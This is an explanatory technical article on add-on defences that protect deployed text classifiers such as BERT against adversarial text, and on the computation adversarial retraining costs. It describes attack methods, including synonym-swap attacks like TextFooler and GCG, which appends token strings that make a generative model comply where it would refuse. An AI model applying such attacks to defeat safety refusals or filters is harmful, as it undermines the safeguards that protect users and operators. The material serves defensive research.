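# Add-on defences against adversarial text for models already in service

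## What an attack on a text model does and what counts as a plug-in defence

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, or "favourable" or "hostile" to a review. Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, learned during training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly and without changing its meaning to a human, so that the model gives a wrong output. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on inputs altered during training to raise its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. This normally changes every weight and takes a lot of computation. A plug-in defence is the alternative for a deployed model, one that already serves users and whose weights the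 operator cannot or does not want to change. The operator attaches a separate module to resist adversarial examples and leaves the model's own weights frozen (unchanged).

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) includes an example from a film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack program replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and a sentiment classifier reversed its label. A person reads the same complaint in both versions. A spam sender can likewise reword or misspell a few words until the filter lets the message through.

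Let f be the classifier, x the original text, y its true label and x′ the altered text. An attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y and a similarity score Sim(x, x′) is at or above a threshold that the tester chooses. The score is an imperfect substitute for a human reader's judgement. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label originals and altered versions in a shuffled mix, the labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of examples from a textual entailment task, which asks whether a second sentence follows from the first. Some substitutions in the entailment task do change the correct answer. For example, a sentence about a running "kid" may follow from its premise, while the same sentence about a "girl" does not.

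### How a transformer turns text into a label

The target in most of these experiments is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, and a defence module can attach to the parts of a transformer. *PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model processes text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, pieces of words. An embedding layer then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. For a text of n tokens and vectors of length d, the result is a table Z₀ with n rows and d columns. Each transformer layer computes a new table from the one below, Zₗ = Transₗ(Zₗ₋₁). These intermediate tables are called hidden states.

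In each layer, an operation called attention lets tokens affect one another by computing each token's new vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the text. The classification head comes last and is typically a single layer that turns the final hidden state into one raw score, or logit, per label. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

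The base version of BERT has 12 layers, vectors of length 768 and about 110 million weights. A simple two-label head on top of it has 1,538 weights (768 × 2 + 2), so replacing the head alone takes much less computation than retraining the model.

The same sequence explains why a small edit can cause an error. A misspelling may split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces with different embeddings, and attention then spreads the difference to the vectors of the other tokens. A synonym also has a different embedding, and the model may have learned to link the label to the original word much more strongly than the word's meaning justifies.

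### How attackers alter text and what they can see

Character changes alter the string the model receives but leave the word recognisable to a person, as when "foolish" becomes "folish" or "fo0lish". Synonym substitution replaces words with others of similar meaning. Other attacks leave the original text unchanged and append a string of tokens, often gibberish; these are used mostly against models that generate text. In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) regard character changes as easier to stop than synonym substitution, because a spell checker in front of the model can undo them. A spell checker does not catch a well-chosen synonym, because the word is spelled correctly.

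Such edits have fooled commercial services. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tested their attack on sentiment and toxicity classifiers from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. On film reviews, it succeeded every time against the Amazon and Microsoft services, and human readers still recognised 94.9% of the altered texts correctly. The attack may be less useful for spam, because a message that gets past the filter with a broken link may be useless to its sender. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that TextBugger altered about 9% of the web addresses in a collection of emails and 98% of those in a collection of tweets.

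These attacks act on a finished model; tampering with training data is a separate threat. The attacker's methods depend on what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, usually by sending texts to a service over the internet. Many services return a confidence score for each label as well as the label itself, and these scores help the attacker a great deal. Jin and colleagues' attack uses them to choose which words to replace. When the researchers chose the words at random instead and kept the share of altered words the same, BERT's accuracy on film reviews under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3%.

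An attacker can also prepare examples on one model and try them on another. Jin and colleagues tested two other classifiers in each task on altered texts that had fooled BERT. Those classifiers got only 58% and 55% right on textual entailment, but 84% and 85% on long film reviews. Hiding a service's scores therefore helps, but it does not prevent attacks prepared on a substitute model.

Testers usually limit what the attacker may do. Without a limit, some attacks alter every word in a sentence. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) allowed changes to at most 30% of the words in short news items and 10% in film reviews. They also allowed at most 50 candidate synonyms per word and capped the total number of queries at 50 times the number of words in the text. For an average news item of 44 words, this allows 13 altered words and 2,200 queries. Real attackers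 need not keep to these limits, so the results hold only for attacks that do.

Six attacks recur in the tests:

- TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, is a black-box attack that replaces the most influential words with close synonyms.
- TextBugger works in white-box and black-box settings and mixes misspellings, look-alike characters and near-synonyms.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, is a black-box attack that takes its replacement words from BERT, so that they fit the surrounding sentence.
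- PWWS is a black-box attack that picks synonyms according to the importance of each word and the effect of the swap on the model's confidence.
- BAE is a black-box attack that, as *Breaking BERT* (2025) describes it, replaces or inserts tokens that a masked language model (one trained to fill in blanks) proposes.
- GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, is a white-box attack that finds a token string which, appended to a request, makes a text-generating model comply where it would otherwise refuse.

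Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, reviewed 14 black-box attacks published between 2018 and 2020. Ten alter words, three alter characters and one alters whole sentences. All but the sentence-level attack search by trying one alteration after another on the target model. The standard set of attacks has changed little since. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, still relied on TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, in part because TextAttack, the software library that supplies them, has limited support for newer methods. They ran the attacks with default settings, as Zheng and colleagues had done. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the whole defended system, so good results against the standard set are weak evidence of how well a defence would withstand one.

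### How testers measure the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that it still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one, so an input that the model got wrong from the start counts as wrong here too. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works. Testers usually count it only over inputs that the model first got right, since a text that the model already misclassifies needs no attack. If all the figures come from the same inputs, then:

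attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy)

Wang and colleagues report that an undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 92.09% on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and an accuracy of 6.32% under the TextFooler attack. The attack success rate is therefore 1 − 6.32/92.09 = 93.14%. The remaining 6.86% is the share of initially correct inputs that the model still classified correctly under attack. It is higher than the 6.32% accuracy under attack because that accuracy is calculated over all inputs, including those the model got wrong before the attack.

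Half a percentage point hardly matters, but the gap grows as clean accuracy falls. The table also includes results from the same experiments for three defences: DNE, which trains the model on mixtures of synonyms; ALS, which softens the labels used in training; and AdvFooler, which adds randomness to the hidden states. MRPC is a paraphrase task, and MR is another set of film reviews.

| Model, dataset and attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) | 100 minus success rate (%) |
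|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, TextFooler | 92.09 | 6.32 | 93.14 | 6.86 |
| BERT with DNE, MRPC, TextFooler | 73.04 | 21.97 | 69.92 | 30.08 |
| BERT with ALS, MR, PWWS | 85.65 | 21.20 | 75.25 | 24.75 |
| BERT with AdvFooler, MR, PWWS | 83.28 | 20.87 | 74.94 | 25.06 |

For DNE the two quantities differ by eight points. The order of the last two rows depends on the measure. ALS gets more inputs right under attack, but attacks on AdvFooler have a lower success rate because its clean accuracy is lower. The margins here are tiny, but any defence can lower the attack success rate by getting more inputs wrong before an attack, so the rate should be reported with clean accuracy.

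Published numbers do not always fit the formula exactly. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but calculated the other measures from 1,000 random samples. Their undefended BERT scored 94.5% on clean news items and 19.1% under TextFooler. The formula gives a success rate of 79.8% for those scores, but they report 79.6%.

Testers also report the average number of queries, meaning texts the attacker submits to the model while attacking one input. The number matters to a black-box attacker because services restrict free use and a long run of near-identical messages may draw attention. Attacks that do similar damage can need very different numbers of queries. On film reviews from the IMDB website, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% with an average of 1,134 queries, while BERT-Attack cut it to 11.4% with 454.

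A defence that increases the number of queries an attack needs makes the attack take more work. PURE, the module that Wang and colleagues propose, raised TextFooler's average on SST-2 from 87 queries to 134. A program can still send that many easily, so a higher count alone offers modest protection. Counts also grow with the length of the text (TextFooler averaged 166 queries on 20-word reviews and 4,403 on 885-word news articles), so comparisons make sense only within one dataset.

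### What makes a defence a plug-in

Researchers use "add-on", "plug-and-play" and "patch" loosely. Whether a module suits a model already in service depends on whether the model's weights stay frozen, what access the module needs, and whether the operator can remove it.

Freezing the model spares the operator from retraining it. Earlier tests also remain useful, because the model that passed them has not changed.

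Access decides who can use the defence at all. The least demanding modules need only the text. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) presents ATINTER, a rewriter: a separate language model that tries to restore an altered input before the deployed model reads it. Someone who merely rents a classifier from another company could put such a rewriter in front of it. A detector that compares the model's confidence across several versions of a text needs output scores as well. *DiffuseDef* (2024) removes noise from hidden states, and only a party that runs the model itself can reach those. (The method also combines this step with adversarial training, so the full recipe does not start from an untouched model.)

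A module can need different access to the model in training than in service. Zheng and colleagues' PlugAT, for example, consists of prefix vectors, which are trained vectors placed before the real input at one or more layers. Training them requires gradients through the frozen model, but running them requires only the ability to insert vectors at those layers.

If the module harms ordinary traffic or a new attack defeats it, the operator can remove it and return to the original model, which is unchanged. The operator removes a rewriter by sending text straight to the model again, and removes prefix vectors by leaving them out.

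Some modules that look like plug-ins require the developer to fine-tune the model, or train it further on the task. PURE has no weights of its own and subtracts the dominant direction from the last layer's token vectors. Wang and colleagues describe it as a plug-and-play add-on, but they fine-tune the entire model with it in place. Wang and Wang's Random Substitution Encoding swaps in random synonyms before the embedding layer, and the model has to train on the swapped text. The detector in RAPID, the system from *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023), trains jointly with the model it protects.

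These methods do not meet the freezing requirement because training changes the model's weights, and they do not meet the removal requirement because taking the module out does not undo those changes. They may suit an operator who is about to fine-tune anyway, but their results do not carry over to a frozen model. PURE raised accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 6.32% to 30.37%, but it did so with the module and the fine-tuned weights together.

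SHIELD is harder to classify because it retrains only the last layer. Le and colleagues keep the other layers fixed and replace that layer with several new heads, which SHIELD combines in proportions that depend on the input and partly on chance. An attacker who tries one alteration after another then gets inconsistent scores. The researchers present it as a patch for deployed models, like a software patch. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* instead groups it with the methods that require retraining, on the ground that such defences cannot move to another model or dataset unless the classifier is retrained.

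Whether SHIELD counts as a plug-in defence depends on why the operator wanted the weights frozen. It qualifies if the aim was to limit cost, because it needs no training data beyond the original set, and BERT's average F1 score on clean text (a measure akin to accuracy) stayed at 0.91. It does not qualify if the aim was to keep a model whose behaviour the operator had already checked, because every prediction now comes from a new final layer. An operator can still treat it as a plug-in by storing the old final layer, so that the defence can be removed, and by testing the patched model on ordinary inputs as though it were new.

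## What adversarial retraining costs

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, mainly because the developer has to attack the model throughout training. An altered input that fools the model early on may no longer fool it after a few hundred weight updates, so the developer searches for new ones for almost every batch of training texts. This search usually takes more computation than the weight updates.

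### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss L low on the training texts. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low even after the worst small change to each input:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

X is the table of token embeddings for a text (Z₀ in the previous section), y is the correct label, and E is the average over the training set. The perturbation δ is a table of numbers with the same shape as X. Its size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the largest size allowed. The "max" stands for the attacker's search and the "min" for the developer's training.

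The search alters embeddings rather than words because no word lies halfway between "totally" and "fully", whereas a developer can shift an embedding by any small amount and use gradients to choose the direction. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) argues that this makes the simulated attacker stronger than a real one, because it can reach embeddings that belong to no actual word. However, some real synonyms may be out of its reach because their embeddings lie further away than ε allows.

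Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to carry out the search. For one batch of texts, it works as follows:

1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Run the model forward on X + δ to get the loss, then backward to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Move δ a fixed distance α in the direction that raises the loss: δ + α·g/‖g‖.
4. If δ is now larger than ε, scale it back to size ε. This is the projection.
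5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken K steps.
6. Run the model forward and backward once more on X + δ, and use the gradient with respect to the weights to update them.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1, α is 0.03, and δ has reached a size of 0.09. Another step in the same direction increases its size to 0.12, so the projection multiplies every entry by 0.1/0.12 to bring the size back to 0.1.

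Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. PGD needs K of each to search for the perturbation and one more of each to update the weights, though Zhu and colleagues count only the K search passes. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common estimate that a forward pass takes 2 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per weight for each token. A backward pass takes 2 more if it computes gradients only for the perturbation, and 4 if it also computes them for the weights. Each search step therefore takes 4 operations per weight for each token, and a full training pass takes 6.

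| Search steps (K) | Forward passes | Backward passes | Computation relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.7× |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3× |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 6.3× |

The last column is (4K + 6)/6. Lowering K reduces the computation needed for training but weakens the simulated attacker. Zhu and colleagues cite work on images in which models trained with a small K failed against stronger attacks.

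### How FreeLB and TAVAT save work

PGD uses the weights' gradients only in its final pass. Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB collects them during the search. At each of the K steps, it computes gradients for both δ and the weights, and adds 1/K of the weights' gradient to a running total. It updates the weights once with that total after the last step, so it needs K forward and backward passes instead of K + 1. This resembles training on a batch K times as large that contains each text at every stage of the attack. An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the weights at every search step, so each perturbation targets weights that have already changed. FreeLB avoids this by waiting until the search ends.

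He and colleagues' estimate implies that the extra gradients increase the arithmetic in a search step from 4 operations per weight and token to 6, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as almost free. A PGD program that skips these gradients during the search would do the same amount of arithmetic as FreeLB at K = 3 and less at K = 8. FreeLB's advantage therefore depends partly on whether the PGD program it replaces computes them.

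*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) builds on FreeLB by storing one perturbation for every token in the vocabulary. When a word such as "totally" appears in a new text, the search starts from the perturbation it found for that word last time. TAVAT also allows larger perturbations for tokens with larger gradients, whereas FreeLB limits only the total for the whole text. Li and Qiu claim only that their method adds no overhead to earlier embedding-based methods. With the same number of steps, K, TAVAT needs as many passes as FreeLB, but it can save work if the better starting point lets a developer use fewer steps.

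### Measured training times on BERT

In 2022, Zheng and colleagues timed four adversarial training methods on BERT, using a single RTX 3090 graphics processor. One of them, InfoBERT, adds two penalties based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The table gives each method's speed relative to PGD and the model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

| Method | Speed on SST-2 | Accuracy under attack, SST-2 (%) | Speed on IMDB | Accuracy under attack, IMDB (%) |
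|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | not given | 4.9 | not given | 12.2 |
| PGD | 1× | 16.5 | 1× | 34.5 |
| InfoBERT | 1.3× | 18.3 | 1.2× | 32.4 |
| FreeLB | 2.1× | 14.4 | 3.4× | 27.2 |
| TAVAT | 2.8× | 13.5 | 4.1× | 21.2 |

The faster methods gave less protection, most clearly on the long IMDB reviews, where TAVAT ran four times as fast as PGD but added well under half as much protection. Zhu and colleagues had found FreeLB more robust than PGD, but they measured how much small changes to each embedding could raise the loss. A model can do well on that measure and still fail when an attacker swaps real words.

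FreeLB measured 2.1 and 3.4 times as fast as PGD, which its reuse of gradients cannot explain alone. With the same number of search steps, K, FreeLB needs K passes and PGD needs K + 1, so FreeLB should be at most twice as fast. The two methods probably ran with different numbers of steps.

A later comparison removes some of this doubt. Wang and colleagues set PGD, FreeLB and InfoBERT to five gradient steps each and timed them on MRPC, the paraphrase task. PGD took 3.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB 2.6 times and InfoBERT 3.8 times. FreeLB was about 1.3 times as fast as PGD, close to the 1.2 expected from the pass counts, and InfoBERT was now the slowest. TAVAT took only 1.6 times as long as fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues did not set it to five steps, so that figure is weak evidence of its efficiency at the same number of steps.

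A threefold increase in training time may be manageable for a model the size of BERT, because fine-tuning is short, but it matters more as models grow. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on formal reasoning, used FreeLB to make a base-size model less sensitive to grammatical noise. When the team moved to the large version of mDeBERTa-v3, a multilingual relative of BERT, it dropped FreeLB because the repeated passes multiplied the training time. It switched to a lighter consistency penalty that had achieved the same score on the smaller model.

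### Costs on larger classifiers

He et al. give the most recent detailed figures. They attached a two-label head to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it to classify IMDB reviews. They then compared three forms of adversarial training.

R2D2 trains on real altered text. It uses GCG, here to append 10 tokens that flip the classifier's label, and keeps the results in a pool that it refreshes as the model changes. Latent adversarial training (LAT) runs PGD on the hidden states of an intermediate layer, here layer 4, and updates all the weights. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) runs PGD on the embeddings. In He and colleagues' version, CAT freezes the original weights and trains LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added alongside them.

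| Training method | Share of weights trained (%) | Operations per step (trillions) | Clean accuracy | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | none | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| R2D2 | 100 | 3,750.4 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| LAT | 100 | 167.0 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| CAT | 0.56 | 184.5 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

A step here means training on one text of 512 tokens. By the same estimate, an ordinary training pass on such a text takes about 23 trillion operations, so LAT takes roughly 7 times as many, CAT 8 times and R2D2 more than 160 times.

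R2D2 needs so much computation because it has to test tokens one substitution at a time. By the fifth and last round of training on Llama, GCG ran for 23 iterations on each text and tested 128 candidate substitutions in each iteration. Altering a single text therefore took 2,944 forward passes, not counting the gradients. Training on the results accounted for less than 3% of R2D2's computation. The computation per step also depends on how many training texts the search is spread over, so a longer training run on the same pool would lower it.

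CAT's result matters most to anyone considering a small add-on module, because CAT trains only about one weight in 180 and still needs more computation per step than LAT, which trains them all. In the estimate, one unit is one operation per weight and token, or 3.84 trillion operations for a model of this size and a text of 512 tokens. CAT's ten search steps take 4 units each, or 40 altogether, and the update on the clean and perturbed versions of the text takes another 8. That makes 48 units, or about 184 trillion operations, and the search accounts for five-sixths of them.

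Freezing most of the weights reduces only the computation for the update, which is smaller than that for the search. If CAT trained every weight, the update would take 12 units instead of 8 and the total would be 52 instead of 48, so training only 0.56% of the weights saves about 8% of the computation. The search still runs through the full model at every step, and gradients still have to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters and the embeddings.

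LAT's search needs slightly less computation per step because its backward pass stops at layer 4. LAT also used 8 search steps to CAT's 10, so the comparison slightly favours LAT. With 8 steps, CAT would need about 154 trillion operations, slightly fewer than LAT. But when He and colleagues timed both methods with 8 steps each on two smaller models, CAT was slower on both. On Pythia-1.4B it took 0.79 seconds per step against LAT's 0.65, and on Qwen2.5-3B it took 0.86 against 0.65. Peak memory was almost identical on Pythia, at about 25 gigabytes, and 9% lower for CAT on Qwen.

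To substantially reduce the compute needed for training, a developer has to shorten the search or run it through less of the model. LAT-ReFT, proposed by He and colleagues, does the latter by searching on a pruned copy of the model.

### Adding altered texts to the training data

A simpler approach is data augmentation, which means attacking the model once, adding the altered texts to the training set with their original labels, and fine-tuning as usual. This moves the search for altered texts out of the training loop, but the search still takes a lot of compute. TextFooler averages 87 queries per SST-2 sentence, and each query is a forward pass. A query takes 2 operations per weight per token and a training pass takes 6, so generating one altered sentence takes as much compute as training on that sentence 29 times.

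Wang and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with increasing amounts of altered data. They first doubled the training set by adding one altered version of every sentence, then added more versions until the set was five times its original size. They measured the average share of its accuracy that the model lost under the TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS attacks. More altered data generally reduced the drop in accuracy, but the gains levelled off when the set was four to five times its original size.

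None of the augmented models matched PURE, which lost 58% of its accuracy on average, compared with 82% for ordinary fine-tuning. PURE also involves fine-tuning, so this comparison is between two ways of retraining. The test covers one dataset and one small model, and gains may stop at a different level elsewhere. They may plateau because the altered texts stay fixed while the model changes. The model learns to handle those particular texts, and an attacker then searches for new ones. R2D2 addresses this problem by refreshing its pool, which requires repeated searches.

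### Costs other than computation

The operator also has to validate the retrained model. For example, a spam filter may quarantine messages above a confidence of 0.9, a threshold that suited the old model's scores. Retraining can shift the scores even where the labels stay the same, so the operator needs to recheck the threshold and rerun any tests for particular languages, customers or kinds of message.

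Adversarial retraining may also worsen results on some ordinary inputs, though the evidence is mixed. Zhu and colleagues note that adversarial training has lowered image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images by as much as 10% to 15%, but they found small gains on language tasks. FreeLB raised BERT's score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and Li and Qiu report 80.9 with TAVAT. In Wang and colleagues' tests on SST-2, however, PGD lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 91.2% and TAVAT lowered it to 90.5%. On Llama, LAT lowered it from 98% to 95%. For a service that handles a million ordinary texts a day, a three-point drop would mean 30,000 more errors a day. Even when average accuracy is unchanged, accuracy may have fallen on some inputs and risen on others.

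Training may fail. When Zhu and colleagues ran PGD five times on one similarity task, one run did not converge. To keep Llama's clean accuracy from collapsing under R2D2, He and colleagues had to use a lower learning rate and smaller batches. They also tried several layers and perturbation sizes for LAT, and the best combination differed for each of their three models. The cost per step doesn't include such trial runs, and a developer with a new model should expect to need some.

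The developer may have to repeat all this for each task, because robustness transfers poorly between datasets. Zheng and colleagues trained BERT with PGD on IMDB and tested it on SST-2, another set of film reviews. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 5.4%, compared with 16.5% for a model trained with PGD on SST-2 and 4.9% for one with no adversarial training. Transfer from SST-2 to IMDB was better, at 20.0% compared with 34.5%, but clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 94.6% to 89.9%. An operator who runs ten tasks on one shared model with ten small heads would then end up with ten full models. Each copy of a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B takes about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

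Many operators cannot retrain the model they use. Those who reach it only through a provider's API have no access to its weights or to the gradients that projected gradient descent (PGD) needs. If the provider offers fine-tuning on uploaded examples, data augmentation may still be possible. Otherwise the defence has to be outside the model.

### When retraining is the better choice

Retraining makes most sense for an operator who owns the weights, has few tasks and was going to fine-tune the model anyway. The operator would have to validate the fine-tuned model either way, so adversarial training adds computation but not a separate round of validation. It can also be cheaper for a busy service, because the operator pays for it once. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with PGD, FreeLB, InfoBERT or TAVAT ran as fast in service as an ordinarily fine-tuned one, but a rewriter runs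 a second language model on every request.

Retraining can also give much stronger protection. In He and colleagues' tests on Llama, LAT cut the success rate of GCG from 0.97 to 0.02, while LAT-ReFT, with 0.0066% of the weights trainable, cut it to 0.15. Against an attack that tries random suffixes, LAT cut the success rate from 0.93 to 0.00. If each successful attack would do serious harm, an operator may find this difference worth the extra computation and the three-point loss of clean accuracy.

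These figures come from attacks on 100 texts, so the gap between 0.02 and 0.15 is about 13 texts. The GCG attack ran for only 10 rounds, and LAT had trained the model on perturbations to the last 20 tokens, where the attack placed its suffix. A longer attack, or one that altered words in the body of the review, could succeed more often.

On short inputs, the benefit of retraining can depend heavily on the method. He and colleagues also tested Pythia-1.4B on PasswordMatch, an artificial task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, where a 10-token suffix is a large change. LAT, which searches over hidden states, barely helped, and GCG's success rate was 0.88 compared with 0.92 on the undefended model. R2D2, which uses more compute to search over real tokens, cut the rate to 0.04.

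## Training small modules inside a frozen model

An operator who runs a model on their own machines can compute gradients through it, and so can adversarially train a small module while every original weight stays frozen. As seen in the figures for CAT, training fewer weights saves little computation by itself, so the main benefits are that the model stays intact and the module is easy to store and replace. PlugAT, from 2022, adds vectors that the model processes alongside the text. LAT-ReFT, from July 2026, edits the hidden states of the last few tokens.

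### How PlugAT adds vectors to BERT

PlugAT places trained vectors in front of the real text, where attention can mix them into the vectors of the real tokens. Five are virtual input tokens, which have the same length as word embeddings (768 in BERT-base) and pass through all 12 layers as if they were words.

The module also has 35 separate vectors for each layer. These do not travel upwards. When a layer has finished, the program drops that layer's 35 vectors from the table of hidden states and puts the next layer's 35 in their place:

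Zₗ = Transₗ(Aₗ₋₁ ; Zₗ₋₁ without its first 35 rows)

Aₗ₋₁ is the layer's set of 35 vectors, and the semicolon means the program stacks one table on top of the other. The virtual tokens influence the whole model from the bottom, while the per-layer vectors let training adjust each layer separately.

Zheng and colleagues found the per-layer vectors hard to train directly because the result depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values, so they trained a small two-layer network to generate the vectors. The first layer turns a trained seed vector into 512 numbers, the tanh function squeezes each number to between −1 and 1, and the second layer turns the result into vectors of the length BERT needs. Once training ends, the outputs no longer change, so the operator can store them and discard the network.

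### The training loop and the forgetting test

For each batch of training texts, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a small random perturbation of the embeddings.
2. Run the frozen model with the module attached, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and move the perturbation 0.03 in the direction that raises the loss. If its size exceeds 0.1, scale it back.
3. Apply the forgetting test described below. If the perturbation fails, return to the previous one and stop searching.
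4. If it passes, repeat steps 2 and 3 once, which makes two search steps in all.
5. Update the virtual tokens, the seeds and the generating network. Leave BERT's weights alone.

Adversarial training can make a model worse at classifying the original text as it learns to classify an altered version. The forgetting test estimates this effect from two gradients of the loss with respect to the trainable weights, g for the clean text and g′ for the perturbed one. Training on the perturbed text changes the weights by −τg′, where τ is the learning rate. The loss on the clean text then changes by about −τ(g · g′), where g · g′ is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries). If the dot product is negative, the clean loss rises and PlugAT rejects the perturbation.

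Suppose there are only two weights and the clean text's gradient is (0.4, −0.2). If a perturbed text has gradient (0.3, 0.1), the dot product of the two gradients is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. Because this is positive, training on the perturbed text should help the clean text too, and the perturbation passes. If the perturbed text's gradient is instead (−0.3, 0.5), the dot product is −0.12 − 0.10 = −0.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on that text would raise the clean loss by about 0.022, so the perturbation fails.

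The test only approximates one example's influence on another. The full formula also contains the inverse of a very large matrix of second derivatives, which Zheng and colleagues leave out to save computation. They save more by comparing gradients only for the last linear layer. The test also checks each text only against its own original, so it cannot detect harm to other clean texts.

### How much protection PlugAT gives

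The table compares BERT alone, BERT with PlugAT, and BERT retrained in full with PGD. The last three columns give accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | TextFooler (%) | BERT-Attack (%) | TextBugger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 92.5 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 26.3 |
| SST-2 | BERT retrained with PGD | 92.9 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 43.4 |
| SST-2 | BERT with PlugAT | 92.6 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 41.8 |
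| IMDB | BERT | 94.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 25.8 |
| IMDB | BERT retrained with PGD | 94.6 | 34.5 | 28.6 | 43.5 |
| IMDB | BERT with PlugAT | 93.9 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 44.7 |

PlugAT protected BERT about as well as full retraining did, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Under TextFooler, it beat the best retrained model by 2.5 points on SST-2 and 1.6 on IMDB, but these leads may be due to chance on test sets of this size. The protection is still weak, since TextFooler succeeded on about 78% of the SST-2 sentences that the defended model classified correctly before the attack.

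Zheng and colleagues also removed one part of PlugAT at a time and repeated the SST-2 test.

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PlugAT | 92.6 | 20.8 |
| Without the forgetting test | 91.5 | 21.5 |
| Without the virtual input tokens | 92.1 | 16.7 |
| Without the per-layer vectors | 91.9 | 6.3 |

The per-layer vectors account for most of the gain in accuracy under attack. Without them, it is only 1.4 points above that of plain BERT. Adding more vectors helped up to about 35 per layer, after which accuracy under attack fell slightly. The virtual tokens add about four points and make training steadier, with higher accuracy from the first epochs. The forgetting test works as intended, recovering 1.1 points of clean accuracy while losing 0.7 points under attack, but both differences are small.

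### Where the speed-up comes from

PlugAT trains 9.9 million weights instead of BERT's 109 million. Zheng and colleagues report that it trained 4.1 times as fast as PGD on SST-2 and 6.1 times as fast on IMDB. Some of this speedup may come from how PlugAT searches for perturbations rather than from the frozen weights. It takes only two search steps, collects gradients during the search as FreeLB does, and stops early when a perturbation fails the forgetting test.

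The operation counts from the previous section give a rough estimate of how much time freezing saves. With two search steps, PGD needs 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per weight and token. PlugAT needs about 8, because it never computes gradients for BERT's own weights. That would make it 1.75 times as fast, or 2.25 times if the PGD program also computed weight gradients it did not need. Updating fewer weights saves some more time, but the measured speed-ups are so much larger that PGD probably took more search steps. The paper does not time both methods with the same search, so it cannot separate the effect of freezing from that of a shorter search. An operator who already uses a short search should expect a smaller gain.

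### What the operator stores and runs

After training, the operator has to store 322,560 numbers for the layers (12 × 35 × 768) and 3,840 for the virtual tokens (5 × 768). The total is about 326,000 numbers, or 0.3% of BERT's size. At four bytes per number, they take up 1.3 megabytes, compared with about 436 megabytes for a second copy of BERT.

The stored module may be twice that size. In attention, each position supplies a key, which determines how much weight it receives, and a value, which is the information it contributes. Programs for prefix vectors often train the keys and values separately. The reported total of 9.9 million trainable weights fits a network that generates separate keys and values. In that case the stored module would have about 649,000 numbers, which is still tiny.

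The module adds more computation than its size suggests. Each layer handles 40 extra positions, so a sentence of 25 tokens becomes 65 positions long, and a review of 300 tokens becomes 340. The relative increase is largest for short texts. A program can avoid most of the extra computation by supplying the 35 per-layer vectors only as keys and values, because the rest of the layer then processes 30 positions for the 25-token sentence. Zheng and colleagues report training speed but not speed in service, so an operator with short messages should time the defended model before deploying it.

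### Moving a module to another dataset

Zheng and colleagues report that PlugAT did much better than the retrained models on the same transfer test. With a module trained on SST-2, accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 34.0%, compared with 20.0% for PGD and 22.5% for FreeLB.

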